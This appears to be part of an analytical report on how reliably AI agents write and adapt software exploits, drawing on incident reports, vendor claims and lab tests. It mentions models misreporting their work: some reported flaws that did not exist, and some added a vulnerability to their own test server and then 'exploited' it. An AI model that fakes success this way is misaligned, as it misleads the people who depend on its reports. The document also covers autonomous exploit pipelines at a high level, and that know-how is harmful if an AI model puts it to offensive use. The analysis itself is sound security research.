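The study doesn't report how long the ports took. Even if an attacker needed two weeks to notice a fix, write an exploit and adapt it, about 167 of the 181 days would remain. However, the attacker's figures cover only successful attempts.

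The 181-day median comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone model. All eight fixes took more than 60 days, and half took more than 180. Another nine combinations still had no fix when the study ended, after a median of at least 154 days. Leaving them out probably makes the 181-day median too low. The 21.5-day median also covers only branches that received the fix. Including unpatched branches raises it to at least 71.4 days.

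An attacker who waits for a flaw to receive a CVE number has only slightly less time. For the eight fixed combinations, the median delay from the CVE's publication to the fix was 149.5 days.

Most of the delay came after the fix reached Google's kernel branches. A phone follows one dated branch, which receives only selected fixes, so it can get regular kernel updates and still miss a fix available on a neighbouring branch. For one flaw, a suitable fixed branch was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 remained vulnerable until at least 15 September. The phone received three firmware releases in that time, two of which updated the kernel.

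Even a public exploit did not always lead to a quick fix. The latest firmware in the study was still vulnerable to one of the flaws 44 days after someone published a working exploit of that flaw for the Pixel 10 Pro.

These delays largely reflect how Google handled fixes before agents could write such exploits cheaply, and the company could respond by delivering fixes faster. In the meantime, owners can do little, because they cannot install a fix that Google has not released for their phone. Security teams that rely on Google's Android security bulletins may not know a fix is missing either, because only three of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared there during the study period.

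## What practitioners report about adapting public exploit code

The studies described so far used machines that researchers controlled. Incident responders and threat-intelligence teams see what attackers do to other people's machines, which nobody has set up to suit the exploit. But they mostly learn about attacks that succeeded, so they can't count the ones that failed. They also rarely know whether an agent repaired a public exploit or wrote a new one, so very few of their reports are about adaptation alone.

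One exception is APT45, a North Korean state hacking group. According to The Next Web, the group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and validate proof-of-concept exploits. It evidently thought models were useful for working through public exploits in bulk. It's unclear whether the group ran the exploits or only asked a model to check the code, which would be weak evidence that they work.

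### Google's report on exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system, which Google calls exploit_agent, that turns security fixes into attacks. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after a fix, infers what the flaw was, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. Someone still had to set the system up and connect it to language models. One file included a comment in Russian showing where to enter the access keys.

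The evidence that the AI framework's exploits worked on real targets is indirect. Google found the system on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims, and the records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google concluded that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

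But the same server held scripts for guessing passwords, so some or all of the stolen data could have come from break-ins that used no exploit. Neither Otto nor Riley reports how many exploits the system wrote, how many worked, or which victims it reached with them. The system probably broke into some websites, but nobody can calculate a success rate from this evidence.

Attackers also use ready-made agent frameworks built for security testing. In an alert of 13 November, described in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the FBI said that attackers had used one such framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Such tools can exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics depending on how the target responds, which is a basic form of adaptation. The alert is evidence that attackers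 use these tools, but it doesn't show how often the attacks succeed.

Google reported an earlier case in the May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A criminal group had used AI to write an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the group planned to attack many systems, but errors in its implementation probably interfered. The errors could have been in the exploit or elsewhere in the attack. Either way, the "working" exploit may have failed when the group tried to use it.

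### PaperCut: 440 servers

Attacks on PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing, are better evidence that AI-written exploits can work on many real machines. In late August 2026, attackers combined two previously unknown flaws to break into PaperCut servers. Riley reports that security researchers, including the company Huntress, used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Three days later, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign by attackers who are believed to have built their exploits with language models.

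*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same campaign compromised 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributes the attacks to a suspected Russian speaker. The 395 organisations must have had widely varying networks and settings, so the exploits worked in far more environments than any laboratory study tested, although every target ran the same product.

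These figures don't give a success rate either, because nobody has published how many servers the agents failed to break into. The success rate would be 88% if they tried 500 servers, but less than 9% if they tried 5,000. Some break-ins took under 30 seconds, which leaves little time to write or rework an exploit, so the agents probably ran a finished one. That would be evidence that exploits carry over between servers, rather than that agents can adapt them.

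Someone attacking PaperCut servers left directories open on the internet, and the threat-intelligence company Hunt.io used them to reconstruct the operation in *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (October 2026). The files included instructions for AI agents, exploit code and a second way to run commands on a PaperCut server. An attacker with two methods can reach more machines than with either one alone. The instructions suggest that a person planned the campaign, even if agents carried out most of it.

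### Non-working exploits after the PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, fixed two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. An attacker who combined them could run code on a server without logging in. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work and were probably AI-generated.

About ten hours after the flaws became public, the software developer Taylor found thousands of exploits for them on GitHub. Taylor wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (2026) that they did not work against an ordinary PHP installation. In some cases, the model had added a severe vulnerability to the test server and then attacked that. Many others required a website that already had a different flaw, which let visitors choose which file the server would run. Taylor does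 not say how many of the exploits he or she ran, so the claim that none worked is less certain than the description of what was wrong with them.

Agents made similar mistakes in PoC-Gym, but here people published the results, sometimes with transcripts that looked like proof. Someone could have published a fake exploit in good faith if they had only asked the model whether it worked.

Taylor concluded that the flaws were hard to exploit, which may be right, and that no working exploit existed, which was too broad. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said leading AI models had made it much easier to turn the decade-old bug into a working exploit. Specialists who understood the flaws could therefore get a real exploit with AI's help, while many other people got something that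 only looked like one. Taylor also points out that attackers exploited famous flaws such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell almost immediately without language models, so how soon a working exploit appears depends on the flaw as well as the tools.

#### What fake exploits cost defenders

During the alarm over PHP2Shell, website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline as a precaution, according to Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. Cross reports that the Dutch national cybersecurity centre took down its own site. The shutdowns are not evidence that anyone hacked those sites. The operators were reacting to real flaws, and nobody has measured how much the fake exploits added to the disruption.

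Checking 300 fake exploits would take about 70 hours at the pace of *CrossPloit*'s reviewers. A single team wouldn't need to check them all, but many teams probably checked the same ones. A team might also base a detection rule on a fake, and the rule might miss the real attack.

False reassurance could be more harmful than the wasted time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's server is vulnerable, and only one in ten of the exploits in circulation works. The security team picks one at random, and it fails. Even if a real exploit would always succeed on a vulnerable server, the chance that this server is vulnerable is still

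(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

The team has learned almost nothing from the test. It would have learned much more if it had first run the exploit on a clean installation that it knew to be vulnerable. An exploit is useless for testing other servers if it fails there or works only after someone changes the installation.

### How much help the models need

The security company Forescout tested whether models could help an attacker who had only some experience. Between February and April 2025, it collected more than 50 models and managed to test 44, including some that criminals advertise on hacking forums. The tests consisted of two exercises in finding flaws and two in exploiting them, all involving small programs. Each model had up to five attempts at the easier exploit exercise and moved on to the harder one only if it succeeded.

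In 2026, Forescout repeated the exercises with eight newer models, this time working as agents.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 44 | 8 |
| Solved the easier exploit exercise | 15 (34%) | 4 (50%) |
| Solved the harder exploit exercise | 3 (7%) | 2 (25%) |
| What a person did | Ran code, interpreted errors and steered the model | Wrote the initial prompt |

Forescout reported 2025 failure rates of 66% on the easier exercise and 93% on the harder one. The 93% includes 29 models that never tried the harder exercise because they had failed the easier one. Of the 15 that qualified for it, three (20%) succeeded. The 2025 and 2026 results are also hard to compare because Forescout chose the 2026 models mainly from the best performers, whereas the 2025 group included many small models with little chance of success.

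The reduced need for human help is clearer evidence of progress. In 2025, a person had to steer even the successful models away from bad approaches, and some exploits took several attempts over several hours. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 solved both exercises on their own.

Working alone could also make a model less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder exercise, which its predecessor had solved with a person's help. Forescout sometimes saw the model abandon its plan because of small errors in a command. In the earlier tests, the person working with the model may have corrected such errors before they had this effect.

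These exercises came from public collections, so the models may have seen solutions in their training data. Forescout therefore also asked the eight models to find critical flaws in an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five runs. The test covered finding flaws rather than exploiting them, but it shows how often a model can be wrong when it reports success.

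Only five of the 40 runs found a flaw that met the requirements. Another 28 reported flaws that did not exist or could not be used for the attack Forescout had specified, and seven found nothing suitable. Kimi K2.5, which had solved both exploit exercises, gave a false report in all five runs. Opus 4.6 found a real flaw in three of its five, including one that Forescout's analysts had missed in an earlier review. An inexperienced attacker would therefore have had to sort a few real findings from many false ones, or have an agent test each one on a running copy. When Forescout looked for flaws in the newest version of OpenNDS, a specialised tool produced six reports, and an agent tested them on a running copy and rejected four.

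The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared human-guided and autonomous attacks on live targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needed but did not eliminate it. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while the human-guided attacks could be quieter. Google's analysts similarly said that the frameworks they saw in real intrusions "trade stealth for velocity". A person may therefore still be valuable when an attacker has only a few chances, since an agent's repeated attempts are more likely to alert the defenders.

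### Anyday's 200 "exploited" bugs

On 11 November 2026, the security vendor Anyday Security announced much higher numbers. Its *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) says that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download and run, "exploited" more than 200 bugs in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel, given only the public advisory and the fix for each bug. But Anyday counted a bug if the model achieved "at least a reproducible crash", which can be far short of a usable attack.

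In its announcement, Anyday doesn't say how many of the 200 went beyond a crash. Based on the ratios of working attacks to crashes in *Antiproof*, 200 crashes would correspond to about 175 working attacks at the vLLM ratio or about three at the FreeBSD ratio. Anyday also says only that the model attempted "hundreds" of bugs, so readers can't calculate a generation rate even for crashes.

Anyday also reports that 80% of the working exploits had no public counterpart to copy. This is useful evidence against memorisation, but the total number of working exploits is unknown. The median cost was $25.42, though it's unclear whether that is per crash or per working exploit.

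The one case that Anyday describes in detail was an exploit by any ordinary definition, not just a crash. It used a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code for which Anyday could find no public exploit. For $48.65, its system gained the ability to change kernel memory and then administrator rights. Anyday does not report how often the exploit worked when rerun, whether it worked on other kernels, or which defences were on. The flaw's official severity score of 9.8 out of 10 assumes an attack over a network, but Anyday reports a local attack, in which the attacker already had access to the machine.

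Anyday has a commercial interest in these claims, since it offers the exploits to verified defenders through its own service. Security teams often assume they can wait to deal with a flaw if nobody has published an exploit for it. Anyday's main argument is that waiting is no longer safe if an attacker can cheaply make an exploit in private, and this doesn't depend on the figure of 200. Aftershock provides better evidence for this, because ten of its 17 verified exploits were for flaws that had no published exploit, though its exploits cost more than ten times Anyday's median.

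### Why the 1% figure does not measure reliability

In contrast to these accounts, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on only 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities (1.3%) in its study of the first half of 2026. The rate for all vulnerabilities was about the same.

VulnCheck classified vulnerabilities by whether AI had helped to find them, not by who or what wrote the exploit, so its figures don't show that AI-written exploits work 1% of the time. A person may have written the exploits for all 14. The 1,061 also exclude any flaw that a person found, even if an agent wrote the exploit for it.

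The figure also depends on what attackers choose to do. If attackers had a perfect exploit for each of the 1,061 vulnerabilities but used only 14, the figure would be 1.3%. It would still be 1.3% if the exploits worked only one time in ten and attackers used the same 14 against thousands of machines. Attackers ignore most vulnerabilities because few valuable targets have them, or because there is an easier way in.

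Some of the vulnerabilities may have been too new to have been counted. Among those that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, and a vulnerability published in June had at most 30 days to be counted. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

Poireault also gives figures for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had exploited one. One in 126 is 0.8%, close to the general rate. One in 23,000 would be misleadingly low, mostly because so few of the findings were public.

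The VulnCheck figure suggests that, up to the middle of 2026, flaws found with AI's help were no more likely to be attacked than others. Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind the study, argued that AI was helping defenders strengthen software more than it was helping attackers find flaws first. The number of vulnerabilities attacked within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200, even as the total number published grew.

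Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the developers knew about them) in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. This count doesn't measure how reliably AI-written exploits work, because Google includes a flaw after one known attack, regardless of how many attempts failed or whether AI wrote the exploit.
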